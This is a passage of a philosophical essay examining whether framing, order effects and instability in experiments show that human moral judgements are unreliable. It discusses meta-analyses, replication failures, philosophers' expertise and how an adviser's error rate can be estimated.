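Wording can also convey information beyond its literal meaning. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When told that under the first programme "200 people will be saved", 72% preferred it to a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone. When told that "400 people will die", only 22% did. The two descriptions are equivalent if the numbers are exact, but a reader might take them to mean, respectively, that at least 200 will be saved and that at least 400 will die. On that reading, the programme is better under the first description, and a reader who prefers it only there has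 made no mistake. She might also infer that an official who speaks of lives saved is recommending the programme.

McDonald and colleagues acknowledge the dispute over whether such descriptions convey the same information, and reply that framing effects still show unreliability when the descriptions are equivalent. They are right, but experimenters then have to make sure that their own descriptions are equivalent. For instance, they could write "exactly 200" and state both the number saved and the number who die in each version.

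Another solution is to keep the cases the same and vary only how people are asked about them. *Moral preference reversals* compared killing one person directly to save many with killing one person indirectly to save a few. Participants rated the direct killing as worse when they rated each act separately, but judged the indirect killing to be worse when they considered the two together. The reversal also occurred when the same people answered in both ways. New information in the wording cannot explain this, although people may use a rating scale differently when they have nothing to compare a case with.

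Khalil (2021), in *Why Does Rubin's Vase Differ Radically From Optical Illusions?*, denies that framing effects are errors. Rubin's vase is a drawing that can look like either a vase or two faces in profile, and neither way of seeing it is incorrect. Khalil thinks that describing an outcome as a gain or as a loss similarly gives people a different perspective on it. This is plausible for feelings. A runner who expected to win may be disappointed to come second without being mistaken about the race. But the comparison does not extend to moral verdicts, because an act cannot be both permissible and impermissible.

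Many people treat such conflicts as something to correct. When the participants in *Fallible but improvable* judged the cases again, they removed the inconsistency completely in 46% of the inconsistent pairs. They left it unchanged in another 30%, perhaps sometimes because they did not accept that the two cases were equivalent.

The test still relies on one moral judgement, that the two cases are equivalent. People can usually agree on this much more easily than on the verdict, but they could be mistaken, and how the question is put might influence this judgement too. *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?* (Andow, 2018) investigates that possibility experimentally.

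### The consistent bigot

Suppose a landlord believes that members of a certain ethnic group have no claim to fair treatment. He thinks it right to refuse them as tenants, whether someone describes this as protecting his building or as turning a family away, and the order of the descriptions makes no difference. A framing experiment would not detect his error. If everyone in his town agreed with him, a and b would both be 100% and the formula would show that nobody would change their verdict, yet everyone would be wrong. A neighbour who condemns the practice when she thinks of the family, but excuses it when someone mentions the building, is inconsistent but right more often than he is.

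An experimenter might try to expose the landlord by changing only the applicant's ethnicity. His verdict would change, but he would say that ethnicity is morally relevant. To count the change as an error, the experimenter has to assume that he is wrong about this. She would be correct, but she would be relying on a moral judgement that he rejects. McDonald and colleagues restrict their argument to factors that both sides of the debate agree are irrelevant. They can therefore identify errors without an answer key, but they cannot detect a prejudice that its holder regards as a good reason.

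People can also become consistent without getting closer to the truth. *You're allowed to be inconsistent*, an online essay, gives the example of Carol, who thinks that a homeless person who steals $10,000 from a middle-class family should go to prison for five years. Someone then asks her about a banker who steals $10 million. She first thinks he should get about ten years, but she remembers her previous answer and says life. She has made her answers match without asking whether five years was too harsh. The essay calls this "false consistency". Something similar can happen in training, as with the small language model that became more consistent while its accuracy fell.

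Inconsistencies in a judge's verdicts show the minimum amount of error in them, and a judge whose verdicts are consistent may still be wrong. A framing experiment can give a reason to distrust a class of verdicts if they change with the wording of a case, but if they stay the same, that is only weak evidence that they are true.

### Other judges and secure judgements

Disagreement between people can reveal errors that we would miss by looking at each person separately. If the landlord calls his policy fair and his neighbour calls it unfair, at least one of them is wrong, provided they have the same policy in mind and mean the same thing by "fair". In the car-sale results, 12% of the participants who began with the stranger disagreed with the majority, so if there is one right answer, at least 12% of that group were wrong, whether or not the order influenced any of them.

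Disagreement does not show which side is mistaken, however, and it is no help when a whole society shares an error. Professional philosophers are not clearly better judges, since their judgements waver too. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found no sign that even a high level of academic expertise reduced framing or order effects in the types of scenario they tested. People without expertise can still help by spotting inconsistencies in each other's judgements. *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others’ moral judgments than their own?* (Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with representative samples of the UK population. Participants were more likely to recognise inconsistency in someone else's judgements than in their own. They also spent longer examining the other person's answers, but this explained only a fraction of the difference.

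Another test is to compare a doubtful verdict with a moral judgement that hardly anyone questions, such as that gratuitous cruelty is wrong. Unlike the other tests, this can show which of two conflicting judgements to give up. If a man believes that owners may do whatever they like with their property, his belief implies that he may torment his dog for amusement, so he should revise it. Some judgements may be secure enough for this test. Demaree-Cotton reports Russ Shafer-Landau's insistence that no change of wording or context would alter his belief that it is wrong to torture and humiliate a child. She thinks studies outside ethics give this some support, because they find that framing has less influence on strongly held attitudes, but she notes that nobody has confirmed this for everyday moral judgements.

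The most secure moral judgements settle few of the questions people argue about. Knowing that gratuitous cruelty is wrong does not help anyone decide whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem, because killing one person to save five is not gratuitous. The landlord can agree that cruelty is wrong but deny that his policy is cruel. Confidence is not enough to show that a judgement is secure, since he may be as sure of his view as his neighbour is of hers.

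### If there are no moral facts

Calling a verdict wrong suggests that there is a moral fact it fails to match. Anti-realists deny that such facts exist independently of people's attitudes, but they disagree about what this means for moral error. Error theorists hold that moral judgements are attempts to describe moral facts and fail because there are none. If they are right, anyone who calls an act wrong is mistaken however the question is worded, and a framing experiment cannot separate better verdicts from worse ones.

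Expressivists think that moral judgements express attitudes, such as approval or disapproval, and do not primarily describe anything, so they have to explain how an attitude can be incorrect. Gamester (2022) explains in *Fallibility without Facts* that an expressivist can easily call other people mistaken, because in doing so she expresses her disagreement with them. She has more difficulty making sense of the thought that she might be mistaken herself. Simon Blackburn proposed that this is the thought that she might give up her judgement if she improved, for example by becoming better informed, more imaginative or more coherent.

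Framing effects fit this proposal well. If a woman learns that she approves of an act under one description and condemns it under an equivalent one, she must give up one of the verdicts to become more coherent. The landlord is a harder case because it seems that his view might survive every improvement and still be wrong, yet under Blackburn's proposal he cannot make sense of that possibility. Andy Egan objected that the proposal also makes expressivists smug, since each can regard other people's stable judgements as mistaken but not her own. Gamester replies that when two reasonable outlooks disagree at the most basic level, there may be no determinate answer about which is correct. An expressivist who wants to say that the landlord is simply wrong must therefore deny that his outlook is reasonable, which is another evaluative judgement.

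A more radical response is that it makes no sense to ask whether certain intuitions are reliable. *When do intuitions need to be reliable?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes predictions from expressions of what someone finds compelling. A chess grandmaster's feeling that a position favours white is a prediction, so we can ask how often such feelings are right. But someone may find it compelling that an outcome is better if it is better for one person and no worse for anyone else. According to the post, she may not be predicting anything, in which case it would be a category error to ask how reliable her intuition is.

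This seems right about some intuitions, but it does not make framing effects harmless. A juror who finds a sentence compellingly just under one description and compellingly unjust under another still has to decide how to vote. She may also take each reaction as a sign of what she would think after reflection, which the post counts as a prediction. If her reactions conflict, at least one of those predictions is wrong. Demaree-Cotton notes Sinnott-Armstrong's suggestion that people who do not think moral judgements can be true or false can still call a process unacceptable if its verdicts change with the description.

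The estimate that between 22% and 46% of Haidt and Baron's participants would have changed their answers concerns only what people would say, so it doesn't depend on any view about moral facts. The average errors of 23% and 77% are valid only if a single answer is right for everyone. Someone who thinks the right answer depends on each person's own considered standards can't use those averages. For her, the results establish only the error that comes from people who would contradict themselves, which is 11 to 23 percentage points.

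## How often human moral judgements change for irrelevant reasons

In Haidt and Baron's story about a dishonest car seller, reversing the order of the questions changed the share of people who gave a certain verdict by 22 percentage points. Demaree-Cotton collected 30 results of this kind from seven papers and found an average gap of about 20 points. By her method, about 80% of verdicts would have stayed the same if the question had been framed the other way. That figure is an upper limit, because the gap shows only the smallest share of people who could have changed their answer.

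### Order effects

Between 60% and 96% of verdicts stayed the same, depending largely on the case. The table gives some of the results, as the percentage of participants who agreed with each judgement. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel ran the experiment about Karl, and Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello ran the one about what is acceptable.

| Judgement | One order | Other order | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
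| Karl shouldn't turn the trolley towards one person | 32% | 68% | 36 |
| Karl shouldn't push a man off a footbridge to stop it | 76% | 80% | Not significant |
| Turning the trolley is acceptable | 94% | 78% | 16 |
| Pushing the man is acceptable | 46% | 48% | Not significant |
| A harmful act is worse than a harmful omission | 80% | 50% | 30 |
| Conduct is equally bad whether luck makes it harmless or fatal | 68% | 60% | 8 |

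The order in which people consider the two trolley cases affects their judgements of one case more than the other. People who have just considered pushing a man to his death are less willing to accept turning the trolley, but considering the turn first makes little difference to whether people accept the push.

Demaree-Cotton's average depends on which results she included. She left out 12 comparisons that showed no significant effect, and adding them at their observed values raises the average proportion of unchanged verdicts to about 84%. She also doubts some of the results she kept. Wiegmann and colleagues had only 25 participants in each order, and four other results come from experiments that swapped "you" for "Jim" or "John", which she thinks may be a morally relevant change. Leaving out these results instead also gives about 84%, and making both adjustments gives about 88%. But the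 average is not an estimate for moral judgement in general, because half of the 30 results come from a single paper and a small experiment counts for as much as a large one.

People outside a laboratory may also encounter several frames at once. If three frames each independently had a 20% chance of changing someone's verdict, there would be a 49% chance that at least one would change it. Demaree-Cotton knew of no experiments on how moral frames combine, and McDonald and colleagues still considered the question open in 2021.

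### Lives saved and lives lost

None of Demaree-Cotton's 30 results compares describing outcomes as lives saved with describing them as lives lost. She excluded Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem and Petrinovich and O'Neill's trolley experiment because participants were not clearly asked for a moral judgement in either. McDonald and colleagues studied this saved-or-lost kind of framing, which they call valence framing, and counted the disease problem as a moral judgement because other people's lives are at stake. Nearly all of Demaree-Cotton's results are order effects, so the two surveys measure different things, although McDonald and colleagues describe hers as mainly about valence framing too.

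McDonald and colleagues pooled the results of 146 experiments, from 109 articles and with 49,564 participants, on how wording affects moral judgements. They converted each result to Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. In experiments that gave each wording to a different group, the pooled d was 0.50, which psychologists conventionally call a medium effect. If people rated an act from 1 to 7 and the standard deviation was 1.5 points, a d of 0.50 would mean that the average ratings under the two wordings differed by 0.75 points.

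A value of d cannot be converted directly into an error rate, because it does not show how many people changed sides. If opinion is evenly divided and the answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.50 corresponds to a gap of about 20 percentage points, such as 60% approving under one wording and 40% under the other. If 95% approve under the first wording, the same d means that about 87% approve under the second. As the car-sale example showed, even an exact gap in percentages does not show how many people would change their answer or which answer is wrong.

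The pooled figure is probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect than one that finds nothing. McDonald and colleagues found two signs of this bias. Few of the small studies reported small effects, and many results fell just inside the usual threshold for statistical significance. To correct for the bias, they used a procedure that adds imaginary missing results until small studies are spread evenly on both sides of the average. Adding 93 such results lowered d to 0.22, which corresponds to a gap of at most 9 or 10 points.

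That correction is a guess about unpublished studies, and it can be too severe if the small studies found larger effects for some other reason. A better check is to repeat an experiment on a large scale and publish the result whatever it is. Richard Klein and colleagues did this for the disease problem in the Many Labs project, published in 2014, with 36 samples and more than 6,000 participants. They found a d of about 0.6, roughly half the original effect but nearly three times the corrected average. The framing effect in the disease problem is therefore real and fairly large.

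It is harder to tell how strongly valence framing affects other moral questions. Of the 243 results that McDonald and colleagues compared by type of scenario, 116 used the original disease problem and 91 used modified versions, for instance with a different catastrophe. The effect size (d) was 0.55 for the original problem and 0.46 for all the other scenarios together. It was about 0.53 for the modified versions, so a rough calculation puts the average for the remaining 36 results at around 0.3, before any correction for publication bias. McDonald and colleagues found no significant difference between scenarios that put lives at risk and those that did not, but only 25 results came from scenarios where lives were not at risk.

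Some experiments have found little or no effect of wording. *Reliability of Moral Decision Making* tested framing in the trolley dilemma with 1,040 participants and reported no significant difference in their choices. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, participants judged 15 stories using the word "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". They were more likely to call an act wrong or inappropriate than forbidden or blameworthy, but the effects were small. Some of the difference may be justified, because a person can do something wrong without deserving blame for it.

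Intuitions about which features of a case matter morally may also be more stable than verdicts on the case itself. *Intuitions about moral relevance* (Dabbagh, 2021) discusses an earlier experiment that found no effect of framing on these intuitions. This would help intuitionists, who could base their theory on them instead of on verdicts about trolley cases. But many participants rejected statements that intuitionists regard as self-evident, so the experiment is better evidence that these intuitions are stable than that they are true.

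### Asking the same people twice

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested four types of moral framing effect by showing the same people both versions of each case. They concluded that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of "some of our moral judgments", a much narrower claim than the one Sinnott-Armstrong defended in 2008.

To interpret an experiment like this, we need to know how often people change their verdicts when the frame stays the same. Their other study, *How stable are moral judgments*, provides an estimate by repeating dilemmas after about a week. The 288 participants rated six dilemmas on a seven-point scale, in the same order both times, with only the characters' names changed.

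Besides the 14% of ratings that reversed, crossing the midpoint of the scale, about 11% moved onto the midpoint or away from it, meaning that the participant gave up a verdict or adopted one. The reversals were usually more than slight shifts around the middle, averaging 3.6 points on a scale whose ends are six points apart. They were also spread over many people: 46% of participants reversed none of their six verdicts, 33% reversed one, and only about 5% reversed more than two.

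Participants in *Fallible but improvable* rated 62% of equivalent pairs differently, but 49% of the ratings in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study changed even though the case stayed the same. Ordinary unsteadiness in people's ratings therefore probably accounts for much of the 62%, though we can't subtract one figure from the other because the scales and the intervals differed. This unsteadiness is less of a problem when researchers compare separate groups, because random changes in opposite directions tend to cancel out.

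People who change a verdict after thinking about it may have learned something, so the change does not necessarily make them unreliable. To look for signs of such learning, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited the participants back for a third round, which 241 completed. Between the second and third rounds, 12% of ratings reversed, and the odds of a reversal were about five times as high for verdicts that had already reversed once. The researchers infer that changes generally did not last, whereas they would have expected lasting changes if people had changed their minds for reasons.

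That inference is too strong. Only 12% of ratings reversed overall, so even at odds five times as high, only about a third of the verdicts that had already reversed did so again. Most of the earlier changes therefore lasted at least another week. But a change can last without having any reason behind it, and participants' own reports suggest that most changes had none. Only 16% said they had changed their mind about any of the scenarios after thinking about them or discussing them with someone, and these participants accounted for just 19% of the reversals in each interval. Scores on tests of open-mindedness and reflectiveness were also weak predictors of whose verdicts would change.

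These self-reports are weak evidence, since people often don't know why they changed their minds. Some of the reversals may also be measurement errors, caused by participants reading carelessly or choosing a number almost at random. Those participants might judge more steadily if a real person's life depended on it. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong accept that their study cannot rule this out. The same doubt applies to nearly every experiment in this field, because participants know that their answers won't affect whether anyone lives or dies.

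### Professional philosophers

Professional philosophers' moral judgements can depend on the order in which they consider cases. In 2012, Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of dilemmas in different orders. Among philosophers who considered pushing a man in front of a runaway boxcar before they considered switching its track, 73% rated the two acts as equally good or bad, compared with 54% of those who considered the switch first. The comparison groups showed order effects of similar size. If framing sways people because they have not thought carefully about the cases, moral philosophers should have been less affected than the other groups.

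The order of the cases also influenced which principles philosophers accepted afterwards. The doctrine of double effect holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. Many philosophers use it to explain why pushing the man is worse than switching the track. Of the philosophers who had seen the switch case first, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had seen the push first. They apparently chose a principle to fit the verdicts they had just given. This is a problem for confirming an intuition by inferring it from a principle, because the order of the cases may have influenced both. But philosophers showed no such effect for the principle that killing is worse than letting die.

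Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood objected that a participant may learn from the case she sees first. After thinking about the push, for example, she may notice that switching the track also kills somebody, and judge it more harshly for that reason. Schwitzgebel replied that philosophers who already know these cases are unlikely to learn anything new from a short questionnaire. His reply is convincing about philosophers but not about people who have never encountered a trolley problem. Even if those people do learn something from the push, the participants who saw the switch first judged it without having learned this. At least one group's verdicts about the switch still need correcting, and the objection suggests that they are those of the group that saw the switch first.

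Horne and Livengood also pointed out that perceptual judgements show order effects, so rejecting every kind of judgement that shows them would mean rejecting perception too. Schwitzgebel agreed, and said that the size and frequency of the effects are what matter. He put the typical shift in his and Cushman's experiments at 10 to 20 percentage points.

Regina Rini raised a different difficulty. Peter Singer does not need to consult his intuitions when asked whether a person who would rescue a drowning child must also give to the distant poor, because he has defended an answer for decades. Philosophers who know the trolley problem should likewise remember what they think about it, whatever the order of the questions. She suggested that the philosophers whose answers changed might never have formed a settled view, or might know that their views were unstable and therefore not rely on them.

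Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) responded to an early version of her criticism in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, for which they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant judged two trolley-type cases in random order. They then judged two disaster cases of the kind Tversky and Kahneman invented, one described by how many people would be saved and the other by how many would die. Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. Afterwards, participants reported whether they had known about such cases before, whether they had held a stable opinion and whether they considered themselves experts.

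Philosophers' judgements changed substantially with the order and framing of the questions, no less than those of the other academics. The effects were just as large among people who had been told to reflect, people who knew the trolley problem or the research on framing, and people who claimed a stable opinion or expertise on the issues in the questions.

Fifteen seconds is too short for serious reflection, so the experiment leaves open whether longer reflection would help. Rini also doubted the self-reports, because few academics like to describe their professional opinions as unstable. She was right that the results do not show that most philosophers are susceptible. The gap between 73% and 54% could arise if only 19% of them would change their answer. Still, the philosophers who thought their opinions were stable were swayed as much as the others, so a philosopher's confidence that her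 opinions are stable is poor evidence that they are.

Philosophers do not reason badly in general. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study in which philosophers did better than other people on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short mathematical problems with tempting wrong answers. But skill at such problems may not stop the order of moral cases from affecting their judgements. A solver can check her answer to the test's bat-and-ball problem by adding up the prices, but a philosopher has no comparable way to check whether she would have answered differently if she had read the cases in another order.

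In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2022), Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested expert ethicists and laypeople for five well-known biases and obtained a slightly more favourable result. Some of the biases affected the ethicists too, but in some cases the ethicists had a slight advantage. Training may therefore protect people from particular biases, but not well enough for a philosopher to assume that framing has not influenced her verdict.

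### Smells and bitter drinks

McDonald and colleagues distinguish changes in how a case is presented from changes in the circumstances of the person judging it. A bad smell in the room is an example of the second. If a smell made people condemn an act more harshly, that would be more worrying than most framing effects, because nothing in the question would alert them to the influence.

In 2008 Simone Schnall and colleagues reported that people judged some acts more severely when they were near a foul smell or sitting at a dirty desk. Other psychologists reported similar effects, and philosophers began to cite them as evidence that disgust distorts moral judgement. But when Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin pooled 50 published and unpublished studies in 2015, they found an average effect of only d = 0.11, which fell to about zero (−0.01) after they corrected for publication bias. They also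 said that many of the studies had flaws that would have exaggerated the effect.

Their analysis suggested that disgusting tastes and smells had the strongest influence on moral judgements. In one of the best-known experiments of this type, published in 2011 with 57 participants, Kendall Eskine and colleagues found that people who drank something bitter judged moral offences more harshly than people who drank water or something sweet. Eric Ghelfi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 11 laboratories with more than 1,100 participants and, in results published in 2020, did not find the effect.

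A result about philosophers deserves similar caution. In an experiment by Tobia, Chapman and Stich, the smell of a disinfectant influenced philosophers about as much as it influenced other people, but in the opposite direction. Chance alone would produce opposite effects about half the time, and the poor record of related experiments raises the probability that chance explains this result, though a clean smell may really affect the two groups in opposite ways.

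Emotions may still influence moral judgement. The studies concern disgust unrelated to the act being judged, and disgust at the act itself may work differently. But the claim that a smelly room is enough to distort moral judgement needs better evidence before it can support the argument that moral judgement is unreliable. The argument from framing does not depend on that claim. The disease problem gave a clear effect in a large replication, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman found order effects again when they repeated their experiment with new participants.

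### Steady and unsteady cases

Evidence on framing and on stability over time partly agrees about which verdicts are unsteady. *How stable are moral judgments* found the most reversals after a week (20%) in a dilemma where the agent diverts poisonous gas from five workers towards one. This closely resembles turning the trolley, where presentation order strongly affects verdicts. Only 10% of verdicts reversed when the agent pushes a man off a footbridge, a case in which Demaree-Cotton's sources found no significant order effect. The lowest rate was 8%, for a surgeon who kills a patient to give his organs to five others.

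The pattern of steady verdicts about direct killing and unsteady verdicts about diverting threats has exceptions. In another dilemma, a hostage can save himself and four others by cutting a fellow hostage's throat. This way of killing is as direct as the push, yet 16% of those verdicts reversed. A measured rate should therefore be applied only to cases very much like the ones in the experiment.

In one small experiment, the order in which people considered trolley cases changed the share who objected to turning the trolley by 36 percentage points. In another, it changed the share who found turning the trolley acceptable by 16 points. These effects are large enough to give the woman who was asked about the lever good reason to hold her verdict less firmly if she learns of them, especially if she had just been thinking about the footbridge.

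She has less reason to think that framing determined her verdict about the footbridge, but that verdict could still be wrong. In Lanteri and colleagues' experiment, 46% of participants found the push acceptable when the cases came in one order and 48% when they came in the other. If the question has a single right answer, at least 46% of participants were wrong, and the order of the cases explains almost none of their errors.

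## When errors in some cases count against the rest

The woman who answered the question about the lever now knows that a different wording might have changed her verdict, but nobody has tested her views on a friend's lie or assisted dying. Her error could count against those views if the cases researchers tested are a fair sample of all the cases people judge, or if whatever caused it also affects how she thinks about lies and dying patients.

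A sampling argument can succeed even if nobody knows why the errors occur. An argument from a shared cause does not need a sample, because once people understand the fault, as they do with colour blindness, one test may be enough.

### The Californian wine

In 2011 Sinnott-Armstrong published a broader version of his argument. Besides framing effects, it drew on studies of emotion, mental shortcuts, partiality, disagreement and lack of sleep, and on hypotheses about the social and evolutionary origins of moral beliefs. He concluded that a large percentage of moral beliefs are untrue. As in his earlier reply to critics, he applied the overall error rate to each belief unless the believer had reason to put it in a more reliable class.

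Sinnott-Armstrong uses an example about wine to argue from the reliability of a class of beliefs to the reliability of a single belief in it. Suppose that 60% of the wine sold in California comes from California, and someone buys a glass there, knowing nothing else about it. She should give a probability of 0.6 that it is Californian. If she learns that it came from a shop where 99% of the stock is Italian, she should lower the figure, but until then 0.6 is reasonable, even if the glass did come from that shop. If she tastes the wine and it seems Californian to her, she should still say 0.6 unless she is an experienced taster. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks that someone with a moral intuition is in much the same position as a novice with an impression about wine.

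The rule works for wine because somebody has counted the bottles, but the philosopher Julia Hermann, who criticises the example, points out that nobody has done the equivalent for moral beliefs. The studies Sinnott-Armstrong cites show at most what can interfere with true moral belief. For instance, a finding that tired people reason badly about moral problems doesn't show how many moral judgements people make when they are tired. Hebert (2013), in *Sinnott-Armstrong on intuitionism*, made a similar objection to the 2008 argument, denying that the three studies it cited were evidence against all moral intuitions in all circumstances. Hebert added that a reader to whom the studies don't seem to be evidence for that conclusion can keep her intuitions without confirming them. That standard is too lenient, since a careless reader may fail to notice what a study supports.

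The evidence also varies in quality. In *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, Knobe (2025) recalls that people once commonly took both kinds of effect as evidence that barely noticeable factors easily sway judgements. A priming effect is the influence of an incidental cue, such as a word or an image, on a later judgement. If priming effects are not real, they cannot help establish a general error rate, and the case for one has to rest more heavily on framing effects.

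Hermann also doubts that moral beliefs form a class with a definite error rate, since philosophers do not agree on which beliefs belong to it. Even if they did, the rate would depend on how they counted. A woman who thinks it wrong to set fire to cats presumably also thinks it wrong to set fire to her neighbour's cat, her sister's cat and so on. Her error rate would be tiny if they counted each of these beliefs separately, and much higher if they counted only disputed beliefs. This is the generality problem that arose for sight, with the added difficulty that nobody has a list of the beliefs.

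Hermann's remaining objection concerns how people relate to their own beliefs. A buyer can sensibly say that she knows nothing about a glass of wine except where she bought it. But if someone believes it is wrong for a state to build a wall to keep refugees out, it would be very odd for her to say, "I believe that the wall is wrong, this is a moral belief, and I know nothing more about it." Hermann accepts that people can reasonably assign probabilities of error to their moral beliefs in special circumstances. In one experiment, Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt used hypnosis to make people feel a flash of disgust when they read the word "take" or "often", and the participants then judged wrongdoing more harshly if the description contained the word. A participant might well wonder afterwards how many of his verdicts were correct. Hermann objects that Sinnott-Armstrong treats everybody as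 if they were always in that position.

This objection is less convincing than the one about missing statistics. A doctor may know exactly why she made a diagnosis, but if she learns that a third of such diagnoses are wrong, she should take that into account. But Hermann is right that people seldom know as little about a moral belief as the buyer knows about the wine. The woman can usually tell whether a case is familiar, whether the considerations are closely balanced and whether she stands to gain from one answer. Like knowing which shop the wine came from, this information may place her belief in a class with a lower or higher error rate than the general one.

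### Obvious cases and strange ones

Demaree-Cotton suspects that framing affects most moral intuitions less than it affects those in her survey, because most framing experiments use hard and unusual dilemmas. Besides the evidence on strongly held attitudes, she cites research outside ethics which found that framing effects shrink or disappear when people are personally involved, or when what they are judging is extreme, such as a product in very bad condition. Most people have no stake in a runaway trolley and no strong opinion about it, and neither option is clearly far worse than the other.

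Her inference is reasonable, but it applies only to framing. Personal involvement may make people less likely to be swayed by wording but more likely to favour themselves. A man deciding how to divide his late mother's property with his sister might reach the same verdict however the choice was worded and still be unfair to his sister.

Shafer-Landau's example, that it is wrong to torture and humiliate a child, is as clear as a moral case can be. Sinnott-Armstrong agrees that the risk of error here is low, but says this is because we have special information: we know that the belief is uncontroversial, does not reflect partiality, and stays the same across moods and contexts. Hermann replies that nobody needs such information. Following Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*, she argues that a morally competent person cannot be mistaken about this case, because a mistake makes sense only against a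 background of things the person gets right. Someone who doubted that such torture was wrong would have no standard left for judging anything else. Hermann thinks that beliefs like this one are beyond justification as well as doubt, so she also rejects the intuitionist's claim that people are justified in holding them.

People can still be wrong about what seems certain to them, since people have felt equally certain of prejudices. But Hermann's argument explains why some errors cast much more doubt than others on a person's other moral judgements. If a man sincerely saw nothing wrong with torturing a child for fun, we would not trust him about promises or fairness either, whereas we would hardly think worse of his other judgements if he gave the wrong answer about the lever.

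Kauppinen's *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?* examines Edouard Machery's view that philosophers should stop judging most of the imaginary cases they use. Machery does not extend this doubt to ordinary life, and sees no reason to question the judgement that attacking civilians with chemical weapons is wrong. He thinks philosophers' cases are difficult partly because they separate features that normally go together. For example, violence usually does more harm than good, but in the footbridge case, pushing one man to his death saves five people. Someone whose experience comes from normal cases may have no reliable way to judge such an exception.

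Kauppinen limits the doubt further, arguing that the experiments may not even show how well philosophers judge the same cases in their own work. A philosopher who answers an anonymous survey reads a story without knowing what theoretical question it is meant to settle, and has little reason to judge it carefully. In her own work she would have a hypothesis in mind, compare the case with many others and expect critics to attack her verdict. Regina Rini pointed out to him that philosophers are also most likely to be biased in their own work, because they already favour a theory.

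His defence has a further weakness, because he isn't convinced that philosophers' skill with imaginary cases can be tested except by judging their judgements oneself. If he is right, the experiments may not discredit philosophers' working verdicts, but nothing has shown that those verdicts are reliable either. However, he reports that in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's later experiment, the order of the cases no longer had a statistically significant effect on whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, so an error about a case may not spread to the principles a philosopher accepts.

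Kauppinen also describes a less encouraging study, in which Alex Wiegmann, Joachim Horvath and Karina Meyer asked professional ethicists about a version of the footbridge case with nine people in danger. Of the ethicists who saw this case first, 32% found it acceptable to push the man. Others first considered a case with six options, such as pushing one worker, dropping two through a trapdoor or redirecting another train with four people in its way. In that group, 55% then found the push acceptable in the simple case. Kauppinen replies that nobody can judge six options at once by intuition, and that most ethicists refuse to try. But seeing the six-option case apparently changed verdicts about the simple one, and those verdicts had seemed steady when researchers paired it with turning the trolley. A fair test therefore has to use a range of cases and present them in different ways.

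A 2014 study by Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues came much closer to a fair sample of everyday moral life. The researchers messaged 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada at random times over three days, and asked whether in the past hour they had done, experienced, witnessed or heard about anything moral or immoral. Participants reported a moral or immoral event in nearly 30% of their replies. The researchers did not check whether the participants' verdicts were right, or whether different wording would have changed them. We would learn far more about moral judgement in general from a study that added both checks than from another trolley experiment.

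### What one error does to confidence

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital wants to know whether its ethics adviser is sound. Before testing him, the manager puts the odds at 9 to 1 that he is sound. A sound adviser gives the wrong verdict in 5% of ordinary cases, 40% of hard dilemmas and 0.1% of obvious cases. For an unsound adviser, the rates are 40%, 50% and 10%. The adviser then makes one error.

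To see how far the manager should lower her confidence, we can imagine giving one case to each of 10,000 advisers, 9,000 of whom are sound.

| Type of case | Sound advisers who err | Unsound advisers who err | Sound advisers as a share of those who err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, chosen at random | 450 | 400 | 53% |
| Hard dilemma | 3,600 | 500 | 88% |
| Obvious | 9 | 100 | 8% |

How much an error should lower the manager's confidence in the adviser depends on how much more likely an unsound adviser is to make it than a sound one. An unsound adviser is eight times as likely to get a random ordinary case wrong, so an error there should lower her confidence from 90% to 53%. An unsound adviser is a hundred times as likely to get an obvious case wrong, so an error there should make her fairly sure that the adviser is unsound. An error on a hard dilemma should hardly change her confidence,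 because an unsound adviser is only 1.25 times as likely to make it. She may also be unsure whether the verdict on a hard dilemma is wrong, which makes it even weaker evidence.

Although an error on an obvious case would be very revealing, a correct verdict on one would raise the manager's confidence only from 90% to 91%, because even unsound advisers get 90% of obvious cases right. Correct verdicts on random ordinary cases are stronger evidence. After one error on such a case, five correct verdicts on others would restore her confidence to about 92%.

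These calculations assume that, for an adviser of either kind, one error does not make another more likely. If so, two errors on random ordinary cases would reduce the manager's confidence to 12%. But suppose both cases involved drug addicts and the adviser despises addicts. After seeing him misjudge one, the manager could expect him to misjudge the other, however fair he is to everyone else. The second error then adds little evidence against his other judgements, though it confirms that he should not advise on addicts. The example also divides advisers into only two kinds, whereas a real adviser may judge questions of consent well but be unreliable on how to share out scarce beds.

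An adviser can make no errors in a small sample of cases and still have a substantial error rate. If he errs in a proportion p of cases, the chance that he makes no error in n random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 30 random cases without an error, the manager cannot exclude an error rate of 10% at the 95% confidence level. She needs 300 such cases to lower the limit to 1%. She must also draw the cases at random from those he will face, because correct answers to 300 questions about consent would put no limit on his error rate in allocating scarce beds.

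Cases chosen because the adviser got them wrong can't be used to estimate his error rate. A critic's list of the adviser's 20 worst verdicts would look the same whether the critic had searched through 40 verdicts or 40,000. The list shows that the adviser makes some mistakes, and perhaps what kind. It may also include an error on an obvious case, but even that is weaker evidence if the critic searched long enough, because a sound adviser will eventually make one. The sound adviser in the example would be expected to make one in every thousand obvious cases.

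### When errors have the same cause

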